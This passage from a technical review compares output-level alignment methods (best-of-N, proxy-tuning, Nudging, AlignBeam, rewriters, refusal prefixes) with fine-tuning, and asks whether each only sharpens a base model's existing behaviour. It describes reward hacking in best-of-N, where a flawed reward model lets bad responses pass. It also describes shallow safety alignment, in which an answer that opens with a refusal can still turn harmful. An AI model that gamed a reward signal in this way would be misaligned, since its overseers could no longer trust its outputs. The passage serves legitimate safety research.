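All these results take the base model's probabilities as given, but in practice we have to estimate the probability that a model will, say, refuse a request in a helpful way by sampling. If a thousand draws contain no such response, its probability is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. It could be one in a thousand or one in a billion, and finding it by selection would take about a million times as many draws in the second case. The probability also depends on the prompt. Best-of-N theory usually analyses one prompt at a time, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a small change in wording might make a one-in-a-million response common.

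The lower bounds on regret are worst cases. They show that any method, or best-of-N in particular, must have at least that much regret for some combination of base model, true quality and reward model, but not that it does for ordinary combinations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of reward error may make the bounds too conservative. They also treat the base model as a black box and leave for later work whether knowing its internal representations would allow a better method.

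The formula for reinforcement learning gives the optimum separately for each prompt, as if training could set every probability independently. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt and may be unable to represent that optimum. Training a model to refuse requests about explosives will also change how it responds to questions about fireworks, even if training included no reward for those questions. The formula doesn't predict whether the model will learn a sensible general rule or start refusing harmless questions, because that depends on the network and the data.

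## Methods that bring in text or signals from outside the base model

The limits proved so far apply to methods that reweight the base model's own outputs. Many output-level methods also use text or signals from outside the base model, so reading (c) of the claim, that the method adds no information of its own, is false for them. How far it is from true depends on what the method brings in, which ranges from a single number to a complete answer.

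### A score

Of these methods, a reward model adds the least. The base model still writes all the text the user reads, and best-of-N uses only the ranking of the reward model's scores. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) calculates that, with two draws and no ties, this ranking moves the distribution by only 0.193 nats.

Scoring responses can still improve outputs a lot when the base model often produces good ones. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use one outside model to score a response's quality and another to score its harm. They subtract a constant multiple of the harm score from the quality score, choosing the constant on a small calibration sample to keep average harm within a limit. Best-of-N with this combined score gave the best balance of helpfulness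 and harmlessness among the inference-time methods they tested, and came close to fine-tuned models.

When good responses are very rare, the reward hacking described earlier is a risk even if the system can reject every response. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) analyses a system that accepts the top-scoring response only if the reward model rates it acceptable. On a hard prompt, the chance of accepting a bad response rises with the number of draws. Suppose one response in 10,000 is good, and the reward model wrongly passes 1% of the bad ones. In 100 draws, there is a 1% chance of getting a good response and a 63% chance of getting a bad one that passes.

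### A fixed refusal

A filter that replaces failed answers with a canned message adds text that the base model did not write. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to some prompt fail the filter's check, and the model would produce the exact canned message once in a trillion answers. The filter makes that message 300 billion times more likely. Best-of-N can multiply a probability by at most $N$, so it would need at least 300 billion draws to match this.

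The exact wording of a refusal seldom matters, so the filter adds very little if the base model already refuses in other words a third of the time. But if the base model almost never refuses, the filter adds a behaviour that selection could not have found without an impractical number of samples. The behaviour is crude because the message is the same for every request and cannot explain the danger or suggest a safer alternative. The judgement about which requests to refuse comes from the classifier.

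A smaller addition is a refusal prefix, a few opening words that the operator places at the start of the response for the base model to continue. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested a fixed prefix on Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained model with eight billion parameters. The model refused 17.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, on its own and 97.7% with the prefix. A written instruction to be safe did not help. With it, the model refused 15.6%, perhaps because a pretrained model has not been trained to follow instructions.

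The same opening raised refusals of a set of harmless requests from 10% to only 29%. Since the opening does not vary with the request, most of the discrimination between harmful and harmless must have come from the base model. This is good evidence for the claim, because a few words from outside the model were enough to bring out a distinction that it could already make but rarely acted on.

An answer that opens with a refusal can still turn harmful. Chawla and colleagues found that when they guided only the first six tokens of answers from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model, it often produced a refusal followed by the harmful answer. They had to extend the guidance to twenty tokens.

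### Examples in the prompt

Selection fails when good responses have negligible probability, so *Best-of-Better-N* changes the prompt before drawing any samples. It first searches a collection of high-reward examples for ones relevant to the user's request and task. The base model then rewrites the retrieved responses in the format and style the task calls for. The rewritten examples go into the prompt, the base model generates $N$ responses, and a reward model picks one as usual.

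Suppose the probability of a good response is one in 10,000 under the original prompt and one in 100 with the examples added. Best-of-64 would find at least one good response 0.6% of the time with the original prompt and 47% of the time with the examples. The limit on best-of-N still applies, but to a different and better starting distribution.

*Best-of-Better-N* tested the method on safety and mathematical reasoning with several base models. The method performed better for a fixed number of responses and needed fewer responses to reach a given level of performance. It reached 88.7% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 54.4% on the harder MATH-500. The paper also gives a mathematical account of how examples in the prompt can shift a model's outputs towards high-reward responses. Only the final selection step is strictly an output-level method, since the examples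 change the model's input.

Researchers disagree about how much the examples teach the model. *Best-of-Better-N* relies on a base model imitating the good examples it is shown. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) formalizes this as the assumption that responses written after high-scoring examples score better on average than responses written after low-scoring ones. This could hold even if the examples only point to something the model could already do. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) cites experimental evidence for this view, suggesting that examples may select a mechanism the model acquired in pretraining rather than teach it a new relation between inputs and outputs. The paper's guarantee for learning from examples also weakens as the new tasks become less like the pretraining tasks.

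The restyling step raises the same doubt about *Best-of-Better-N*. The base model rewrites the retrieved examples itself, so it must be able to produce a decent version of a good response when retrieval supplies one whose content it can copy.

### Tokens from a second model

A guidance model contributes at many points in a response and can react to what the base model has written so far. The best-known method of this kind is proxy-tuning, which uses two versions of a small model, one fine-tuned and one not. Liu, Han and colleagues designed it for large models that are too expensive to fine-tune or whose weights are private (*Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, 2024).

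At each position, all three models read the prompt and the text so far, and each gives every token a logit. Subtracting the small untuned model's logits from the small tuned model's logits leaves the change that fine-tuning made. Proxy-tuning adds this change to the base model's logits and applies softmax:

$$\tilde p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(s_{\text{base}}+s_{\text{tuned}}-s_{\text{untuned}}\big)$$

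The program draws the next token from this distribution, appends it to the text that all three models read, and repeats.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the user has made a harmful request. The base model gives a probability of 90% to "Sure", 9% to "Well", and 1% to "I", the start of "I cannot".

| Token | Base model's logit | Base probability | Small untuned | Small tuned | Change from tuning | New logit | New probability |
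|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 4.5 | 90% | 3.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 | 1.5 | 7% |
| "Well" | 2.2 | 9% | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.7 | 8% |
| "I" | 0.0 | 1% | 0.0 | 4.0 | +4.0 | 4.0 | 85% |

The change takes "I" from one-ninetieth as likely as "Sure" to about 12 times as likely. The program can multiply the change by a strength setting, $\alpha$, before adding it. In this example, "I" overtakes "Sure" once $\alpha$ passes 0.64. At 0.5, "Sure" would still lead with a probability of 58%.

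In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the ratio of the small tuned model's probability to the small untuned model's, so the support theorem still applies. But the ratio has no upper limit, and the two small models contain information that the base model may lack.

Liu and colleagues found this effect with an arbitrary convention for marking answers. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 7,500 mathematics problems whose solutions give the final answer after four hash symbols. They then used the tuned model to guide untuned models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, which had never been trained on these problems, and more than 99.7% of the responses followed the convention. They conclude that proxy-tuning can make even extremely unlikely tokens the most likely ones.

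It can also bring in facts. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023. The training data for the version they used reportedly ended in September 2021. They trained a small Llama model further on news articles and used the resulting change to adjust GPT-3.5's probabilities for the answers A, B, C and D. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The gain is small, and the set-up favored the method because they found the articles by searching for the test questions. The method added no new possible answers, since GPT-3.5 could already give any of the four letters. But it did add information, because the articles that improved GPT-3.5's choices covered events after its training.

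### Nudging

*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) introduced nudging, a method that intervenes only when the base model is uncertain, whereas proxy-tuning adjusts every token. The base model writes until its most likely next token has a probability below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the model family. A guidance model then supplies one word, and the base model continues until the probability falls below the threshold again. If the guidance model's continuation soon reaches the end of a response, the program appends that continuation and stops.

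Fei and colleagues give the example of a word problem in which 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 get called back, and the question is how many do not. The base model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, answers 21. With Nudging, a smaller chat model supplies the opening "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", neither of which contains any arithmetic, and the base model then works through the steps and gets 17.

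The threshold is a good guide to where help matters because a base model tends to be unsure where safety or instruction training would change its choice. Fei and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of the positions where the aligned model's preferred token was not among the base model's top three, yet only 11% of all positions fell below it. The guidance model supplies whole words, so the two models need not share a vocabulary.

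Nudging replaces the base model's choice instead of reweighting it, so the support theorem does not apply. It can insert the guidance model's word even if the base model gave that word zero probability. But Nudging only intervenes when the base model's confidence is below a threshold, so it does not correct a model that confidently complies with a harmful request. In the three-token example, the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 90%, which is above the threshold, so Nudging would keep "Sure" where proxy-tuning would replace it.

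### Averaging with a safer model

Chawla and colleagues' method, AlignBeam, averages the two models' probabilities for the first few tokens. It translates the guidance model's fifty most likely tokens into the base model's vocabulary and leaves out everything else. With equal weights in the three-token example, "I" gets about 47% and "Sure" about 46%. If the base model had given "I" zero probability, averaging would still give it about 47%, whereas proxy-tuning would leave it at zero. At these positions, the guidance model rather than the base model determines which tokens are possible.

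By default, AlignBeam extends three candidate openings for six tokens. The base model alone then completes each one, and a small judge model picks the safest completion. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised refusals on AdvBench from 17.5% to 94.4%, slightly below the 97.7% from the fixed opening. Both methods refused harmless requests at similar rates, so the guidance model had little advantage over a few fixed words on this test. It should help more when the right words depend on the request.

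### A complete rewrite

A rewriting model can take over altogether. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the base model's probability of writing the draft $y$, and let $r(z \mid x, y)$ be the rewriter's probability of turning that draft into the final answer $z$. The user then sees $z$ with probability

$$q(z \mid x)=\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,r(z \mid x,y)$$

If the rewriter copies every draft unchanged, $q$ equals $p$. If it ignores the draft and writes its own answer, $q$ is the rewriter's distribution and doesn't depend on the base model. Real rewriters, such as the Aligner model described earlier, fall between these extremes. For example, a rewriter might keep a draft's correct explanation of a medicine and add an overdose warning that none of the base model's drafts would have contained.

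An output-level method can do more than refine the base model's behaviour. In the extreme case, a system combines a base model that never refuses with a rewriter that always refuses dangerous requests. Users then see refusals, although the base model's weights and the set of outputs it can produce have not changed.

### The defender's reply

A defender of the claim can answer that these cases do not count against it, because the added behaviour in each comes from a second model, a human-written message or a collection of examples. The decoding rule only combines what its sources supply. Without the second source, the limits on selection apply again.

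Some of the evidence fits this well. When Liu and colleagues guided larger Llama 2 models with a seven-billion-parameter code model, the combination usually did no better than the small code model alone. The formula helps to explain how that can happen. Regrouping its terms gives

$$s_{\text{tuned}}+\big(s_{\text{base}}-s_{\text{untuned}}\big)$$

so one can equally regard proxy-tuning as running the small tuned model and adding whatever a larger pretrained model knows beyond a smaller one. For code, that extra knowledge seems to have been worth little, and the new behaviour was essentially the small model's own. Faults carry over as well. Chawla and colleagues attribute the rise in refusals of harmless requests under AlignBeam to the guidance model's own tendency to refuse.

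In other cases, the gain is hard to attribute to the second model alone, because that model does poorly on the task by itself. Fei and colleagues tested a task in which a model must join the last letters of the words in a name. Gemma-2-27b, a pretrained model, solved 6.7% of the problems, and a two-billion-parameter chat model from the same family solved 4.7%. When Nudging combined the two models, they solved 86%.

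Most likely, the large model had the skill but didn't answer in a usable form, and the small model supplied that form. On its own, the large model also did poorly on simple arithmetic problems, which suggests that it generally failed to follow instructions rather than having particular trouble with letters. Its fully fine-tuned version scored 82% on the letter task, close to the combined score. In the OLMo family, the small chat model, the larger base model and its fine-tuned version all scored zero, and so did Nudging. In these results, combining the models brought out an ability only where fine-tuning also did.

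So a defender can say, probably correctly, that the base model already had the letter-joining skill. But the defender must then accept that a behaviour can be absent from each model's ordinary output and common in the output of the pair, and that such a behaviour is new to a user who receives only the output.

To test where AlignBeam's safety improvement comes from, Chawla and colleagues replaced its safety-trained guidance model with the untuned version. They attribute about half of the improvement to the search over candidate openings and half to the guidance model's safety training. However, the untuned guide was a Qwen2.5 model, and a later pretrained model from the Qwen family, Qwen3-8B-Base, refused about 92% of AdvBench requests unaided. The untuned guide may therefore also have favoured refusals, and some of the half credited to search may be due to the guide instead.

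The reply also makes it hard to contrast output-level methods with fine-tuning, because fine-tuning by imitation gets its new behaviour from whoever wrote the examples. A defender who says that an output-level method adds nothing when it borrows a behaviour from a guidance model must say the same of fine-tuning that copies a behaviour from human examples.

The limits on selection still apply to a decoding rule that has only the base model and a score to work with. A behaviour supplied from outside also doesn't become part of the base model. Chawla and colleagues describe safety as something one can "loan" to a model at inference time, but anyone who obtains the base model's weights can run them without that added behaviour. A fine-tuned refusal at least comes with the weights, even if further training can remove it.

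### Some model must already have the behaviour

A method that borrows a behaviour from another model needs a guide model that already has that behaviour. This is a minor obstacle for ordinary refusals, since many small chat models already refuse harmful requests and the guide can be much smaller than the model it guides. Chawla and colleagues used a safety-trained guide with half a billion parameters to steer a seven-billion-parameter pretrained model, which brought the share of responses judged safe on one harmful-request benchmark to 80.2%. A seven-billion-parameter guide brought it to 98.2%.

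Methods that rely on the base model alone don't need a second model, but they work only if the base model already has the desired behaviour. RAIN lets a model evaluate its own partial answer and go back when the answer looks unsafe. Chawla and colleagues point out that the signal to go back depends on the model's existing sense of safety, which specialised fine-tuning on medical or financial text can remove.

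Running extra models also requires more computation and greater access to the model being adjusted. Proxy-tuning runs three models for every token. AlignBeam takes about twice as long as the base model with one candidate and five times as long with three, while Nudging adds only about 15% to the running time with efficient caching. Liu and colleagues could adjust GPT-3.5 only on questions with a one-token answer, because its interface returned only the five most likely tokens and did not allow them to continue a partly written response.

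If no available model has the desired behaviour, someone has to train one. Liu and colleagues had to fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter model to get the hash-mark convention into a 70-billion-parameter model without changing the larger model's weights. Proxy-tuning reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by moving it to a smaller model, but someone still has to supply the examples or the reward.

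## Token-by-token comparisons of base models and safety-trained models

A guidance model can often make a pretrained model behave much like a fine-tuned one while supplying only a small share of the tokens. This suggests that fine-tuning itself changes few of the tokens a model produces. Researchers can check this directly, because several developers have released both a pretrained model and a version further trained for chat and safety. If the two versions produce the same token at almost every position, fine-tuning too may do little more than refine what the pretrained model already does.

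### Ranking the trained model's words

The standard procedure comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). The trained model answers a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position in the answer, the base model receives the question and the preceding tokens, and ranks every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. The researchers then look up the trained model's token in that ranking. They call the position unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks fourth or lower.

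Across 1,000 questions to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and about 8% were shifted. The paper reports that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted in three pairs of models of this size, two of them trained by imitation alone. The shifted tokens mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot". Words that stated facts were mostly unshifted. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the pretrained model also ranked "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length first. Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

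The pretrained model can be very unlikely to write an answer even when few of the answer's tokens are shifted. A token that ranks fourth or lower has a probability of at most 25%, since three others are at least as probable. If 7% of the tokens in a 300-token answer are shifted, that limit applies to 21 tokens, and the pretrained model's chance of writing that exact answer is below one in four trillion. Its chance of writing a good answer could be higher, since it might word an equally good one differently. Still, the calculation explains how the same measurements can be encouraging for a method that corrects individual tokens but discouraging for best-of-N, which can only choose among complete answers that the model has generated.

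The procedure also makes matches more likely, because at every position the pretrained model is given text that the trained model wrote. A match at the fiftieth token shows only that the pretrained model would continue that text with the same token. It might never have begun such an answer on its own. Lin and colleagues note that pretrained models often repeat the user's question or make up further questions. When given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", however, the pretrained Llama 2 model answered fluently.

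### Differences at the start of a response

The base model and the safety-trained model differ most in the first few tokens. Lin and colleagues found that soon after the fifth token, the safety-trained model's choice ranks, on average, within the base model's top five.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern on harmful requests. They paired 330 such requests with harmful answers from another model, and at each position in the answers computed the KL divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained models' next-token probabilities. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. They attribute this to training, which rarely teaches a model to recover from a harmful opening. People who write example refusals don't begin with a harmful answer and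 then change course. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening for the reward to penalise.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones. Their explanation is that an early token influences every later prediction, so the weights that determine it receive a training signal from many positions, whereas a late token contributes little signal beyond that from its own position.

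These curves can make the later tokens look less important than they are. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at its positions, averaged over responses that the trained model writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The change per token is largest at the start, but most of the total change may still come later. For example, if the first ten tokens each contributed 1.8 and the next hundred each contributed 0.5, the first ten would add up to 18 and the next hundred to 50. We can't determine where most of the change occurs from Qi and colleagues' curve, because they measured it on harmful answers that the safety-trained models would hardly ever write.

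### What a refusal prefix brings out

Qi and colleagues tested whether the opening of a response determines what follows. They placed a refusal prefix at the start of pretrained models' responses to the same 330 requests, and GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmful.

| Pretrained model | No prefix | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
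| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

Without any prefix, the safety-trained versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests, so a five-word prefix brought the pretrained models to about the same level. Qi and colleagues' explanation is that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, and a model learns this from ordinary pretraining data. The differences between prefixes fit this explanation. An apology can lead into many things, including an answer, but "I cannot" is already a refusal, so the model only has to continue it.

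This is good evidence that pretrained models have a latent disposition to refuse, in the sense that they can complete a refusal once something starts it. It does not show that they can tell when to refuse. The researchers added the prefix to every request, and all the requests were harmful, so a model that refused every request after those five words would have scored just as well. Chawla and colleagues' test of a fixed prefix is more informative about judgement because it included harmless requests, of which the pretrained Llama model refused only 29%.

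Even without a prefix, pretrained models also refuse some requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of three pretrained models on 100 harmful requests. They refused 48% on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so the pretrained models distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent. The rate varies widely between models. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used another set of harmful requests and found that pretrained Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%.

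Such averages are not enough to predict how well best-of-N would work. A model that refuses 16% of requests might refuse each of them about 16% of the time, in which case at least one of 18 sampled responses would be a refusal 95% of the time. Or it might always refuse the same 16% and almost never refuse the others, so extra samples would hardly help. The LessWrong test took the most probable token at every step, which gives one fixed response per request, so its results cannot be used to tell which is true.

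### Changing only the last layer

A more demanding test is to see how much of safety training one can reproduce without changing how the model processes text. That is the experiment in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. The researchers froze everything before the unembedding matrix $W$, which turns the final activations $h$ into logits, and added a correction $\Delta W$ to it:

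$$\text{logits}=(W+\Delta W)\,h$$

The correction was trained to bring the pretrained model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of the safety-trained model on the same text. It can change which tokens follow from the activations $h$, but it can't change $h$. Any information it uses about the request must therefore already be in $h$.

The about 3,100 training questions came from four test sets, and the researchers kept other questions from the same sets for evaluation. Each cell below gives the figures for the pretrained model, the same model with the corrected last layer, and the fully safety-trained version, in that order.

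| Model | Harmful answers | Maths problems solved | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66% / 0% / 0% | 3.7% / 14.0% / 23.0% | 34% / 66% / 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 80% / 0% / 0% | 6.6% / 22.6% / 32.4% | 23% / 55% / 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% / 12% / 6% | 22.4% / 27.7% / 44.0% | 33% / 64% / 75% |
| Qwen-3B | 29% / 0% / 0% | 63.8% / 67.0% / 72.3% | 40% / 65% / 74% |

In the two Llama 2 models, the correction removed all measured harmful and toxic output. On average, it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. The truthfulness average combines 94% for the smaller model and 67% for the larger. These figures are imprecise because there were only 100 test questions. Results on the other families were weaker. With the correction, Mistral still gave harmful answers to 12% of the requests, twice the rate of its safety-trained version,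 and recovered only about a quarter of the gain in mathematics. Qwen recovered about 38% of a much smaller gain.

This strongly supports the claim for refusals. The same correction made the Llama models refuse harmful requests and answer mathematics problems better, so the pretrained model's activations must already distinguish harmful requests from mathematics problems. This distinction is coarse, however. The study did not measure over-refusal, such as refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, and its harmful test requests came from the same collection as its training requests.

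Mathematics problems show the limits of correcting only the last layer. One problem asks for the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The pretrained model added the three prices and answered $203. With the corrected last layer, it worked out the three subtotals correctly, as the safety-trained model did, but then added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894 instead of 694. Getting the sum right requires combining numbers from several places in the text, which the earlier layers do. In another problem, the corrected model set out its solution neatly but left out one of the factors and answered 180 metres instead of 540.

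The correction also worked best over roughly the first ten tokens, where the earlier measurements had found the largest differences. It brought the divergence from the safety-trained model close to zero there, but a gap remained later in the response.

"Superficial" here means that the change comes late in the computation, not that it is small. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 final activations and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the correction contains 131 million numbers, all learned from the safety-trained model. The study is therefore weak evidence that safety methods add no information of their own. Lin and colleagues' fixed prompt, which contains three example answers in the desired style, is a much smaller addition and achieved less. With it, Llama-2-7B still gave harmful answers to 7% of the requests and solved only 4.9% of the mathematics problems.

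Changing the last layer is fine-tuning, but the researchers also built a version that is an output-level method because it takes only the pretrained model's highest logits as input and adjusts the logits. They trained it on the 7-billion-parameter models and applied it to the 13-billion-parameter pretrained model. Harmful answers fell from 80% to zero, and accuracy in mathematics rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, a little under two-thirds of the gain from correcting the larger model's own last layer.

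### Newer models and reasoning models

The pattern from 2023 holds less well for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a pretrained model and a chat model of 1.5 billion parameters each. The share of positions where the top tokens differed fell to about 20% early in the response, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. The share fell and stayed low between an ordinary chat model and a pretrained one.

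Most of the disagreement came at the start of sentences, at words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Model size is probably not the main cause, because a small reasoning model from the same family agreed closely with the large one throughout. Size may still explain some of the disagreement, since the large model had about twenty times as many parameters. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is less superficial than the ability to follow instructions.

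How far a model moves also depends on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the pretrained Qwen3-14B model on one set of mathematics questions in two ways, by imitating a larger model's solutions and by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The model's chosen tokens moved an average of 0.98 places from their rank in the pretrained model after reinforcement learning, and 10.6 places after imitation. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the KL divergence was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after imitation. Although it moved the model less, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on those problems more, from 60.4% to 87.8%, compared with 77.2% after imitation. The theory predicts the difference in distance, since reinforcement learning reweights the model's own outputs,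 while imitation pulls it towards the larger model's.

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) found a similar contrast in a 32-billion-parameter pretrained model. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, more than 83% of token positions showed almost no change under one training recipe, and more than 98% under a more constrained one. Even where the trained and pretrained models differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was among the pretrained model's top three more than 80% of the time under the first recipe and more than 90% under the second. Training by imitation changed far more positions.

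The looser recipe, which had no KL penalty, sometimes overrode tokens the pretrained model was confident about. A method such as Nudging, which intervenes only when the pretrained model is uncertain, would leave those tokens unchanged.

Whether safety training mainly changes the first few tokens seems to depend on what it teaches. Training a model to begin with a refusal puts most of the change there, while training it to deliberate about safety spreads the change further into the response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes training a model to reach safe answers through its reasoning. The model's divergence from the base model stayed high throughout its responses to safety questions but low on general questions. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before committing to an answer. Its difference from an unaligned counterpart was spread over the assessment, peaked near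 the token that gives the decision, and then faded. A fixed opening phrase is unlikely to reproduce this deliberation.

### A few tokens can redirect the whole answer

Training can have a large effect on accuracy even when these percentages are low, as an experiment in *Sparse but Critical* shows. The pretrained model wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, but the trained model chose the next token wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. With the stricter recipe, replacing about 38 tokens per solution (3.9%) raised accuracy from 8% to about 25%, the trained model's level. With the looser recipe, replacing about 280 tokens (7.8%) raised it from 8% to 44%.

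The reverse substitution had an equally large effect. Inserting about 29 of the pretrained model's tokens into the output of the model trained with the stricter recipe lowered accuracy from 25.5% to the pretrained level. Most of the inserted tokens were reasonable, and many would have seemed interchangeable with the originals to a human reader. But each one changes the model's input at every later step, so small differences accumulate.

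Both sides of the argument can use this result. The pretrained model wrote more than 90% of the tokens in solutions it would rarely have found alone, which fits the view that the ability was largely there already. But the fully trained model had to run alongside it to supply the rest. A few tokens can matter even more for refusals. If one response begins with "Sure" and another with "I cannot", the first token that differs may be less than 1% of the text and still determine whether the user gets dangerous instructions.

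### Safety-trained text in pretraining data

All these comparisons depend on the assumption that a pretrained model shows what a model learns without safety training. This was roughly true of models from early 2023 but is much less true of later ones. The web now contains many transcripts of chat models refusing requests, and developers also add such text to pretraining data themselves. Readers of *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that, according to Qwen2's technical report, its developers used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining data and mixed in examples of instruction following. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) documents that the developers of Microsoft's Phi models also report using text generated by language models.

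Some researchers deliberately include safety training in pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a user's harmful request. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to the pretraining text, which cut a model's rate of harmful completions from 9.89% to as little as 1.01% before any fine-tuning. A comparison between such a model and its fine-tuned version might find few shifted safety tokens because the model had already learned them in pretraining.

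Older models give some idea of what ordinary text contributes to refusal. LLaMA 1, whose training data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, still refused about half of the harmful requests in the LessWrong test. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some were "incompetent" (the post's term), meaning the model claimed not to understand the request or not to be able to help. A comment under the post reports a 13% refusal rate for Pythia, which was trained on a public collection of text that also predates ChatGPT.

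The post also reports that removing a single direction from the activations of pretrained Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 almost eliminated refusals, as it does in chat models. Fine-tuning therefore appears to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there. The same removal did not work in pretrained LLaMA 1. Fine-tuning may have changed more in that model, although its generally lower ability could also explain the result.

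An operator who wants to run best-of-N on a particular model only needs to know how often it refuses, but the origin of those refusals matters for the general claim that output-level safety methods only refine what a base model already does. If a pretrained model learned to refuse by reading ChatGPT's refusals, the behaviour comes partly from ChatGPT's fine-tuning. The model's small token shifts are then weak evidence of what pretraining on human text alone would have produced.

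## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

According to the common argument, output-level methods can only refine a model, while fine-tuning can change it. If fine-tuning also mostly refines, much of that contrast disappears. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer and reward the correct ones. Many conclude that training mainly "sharpens" the base model, meaning that the model more often gives good answers it could already produce. Others report gains that sharpening does not seem to explain.

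The theory is consistent with both views. The KL-regularised optimum only reweights the base model's responses, but the weights can be large enough to turn a one-in-a-million answer into the usual one. Most users would call that a new ability. So it matters how rare the correct answers were before training, and what made them more common.

### Pass@k and the crossing curves

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, then over $M$ problems its expected value is

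$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For larger $k$, pass@k is also the score best-of-N would reach with $k$ samples and a judge that always recognised a correct answer. The base model's pass@k is therefore the upper limit on the score from selecting among $k$ of its samples.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, in one case by nearly 30%. But with tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, the base models caught up on every benchmark and then overtook the trained versions. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when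 both had 128 attempts per problem. The pattern was the same in programming and visual mathematics.

A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two test problems 5% of the time. Training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to 0.01%, so average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model has only a 2.5% chance of solving the second, so pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to about 51%. Yue and colleagues similarly found that after training, more problems had success rates near 100%, but more also had a rate of zero.

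A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

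Repetitiveness seems to explain only a small part of the trained models' shortfall, since raising their temperature until their outputs were as varied as the base model's helped only slightly. Adding a small KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though such a penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's range. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions stayed well above its base model at every $k$, as one would expect if the examples supplied something new.

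### Problems gained and lost

An average can hide which problems a model gains or loses the ability to solve, so Wu and colleagues compared results problem by problem, mostly with thousands of attempts at each. The table gives their counts for five pairs of models.

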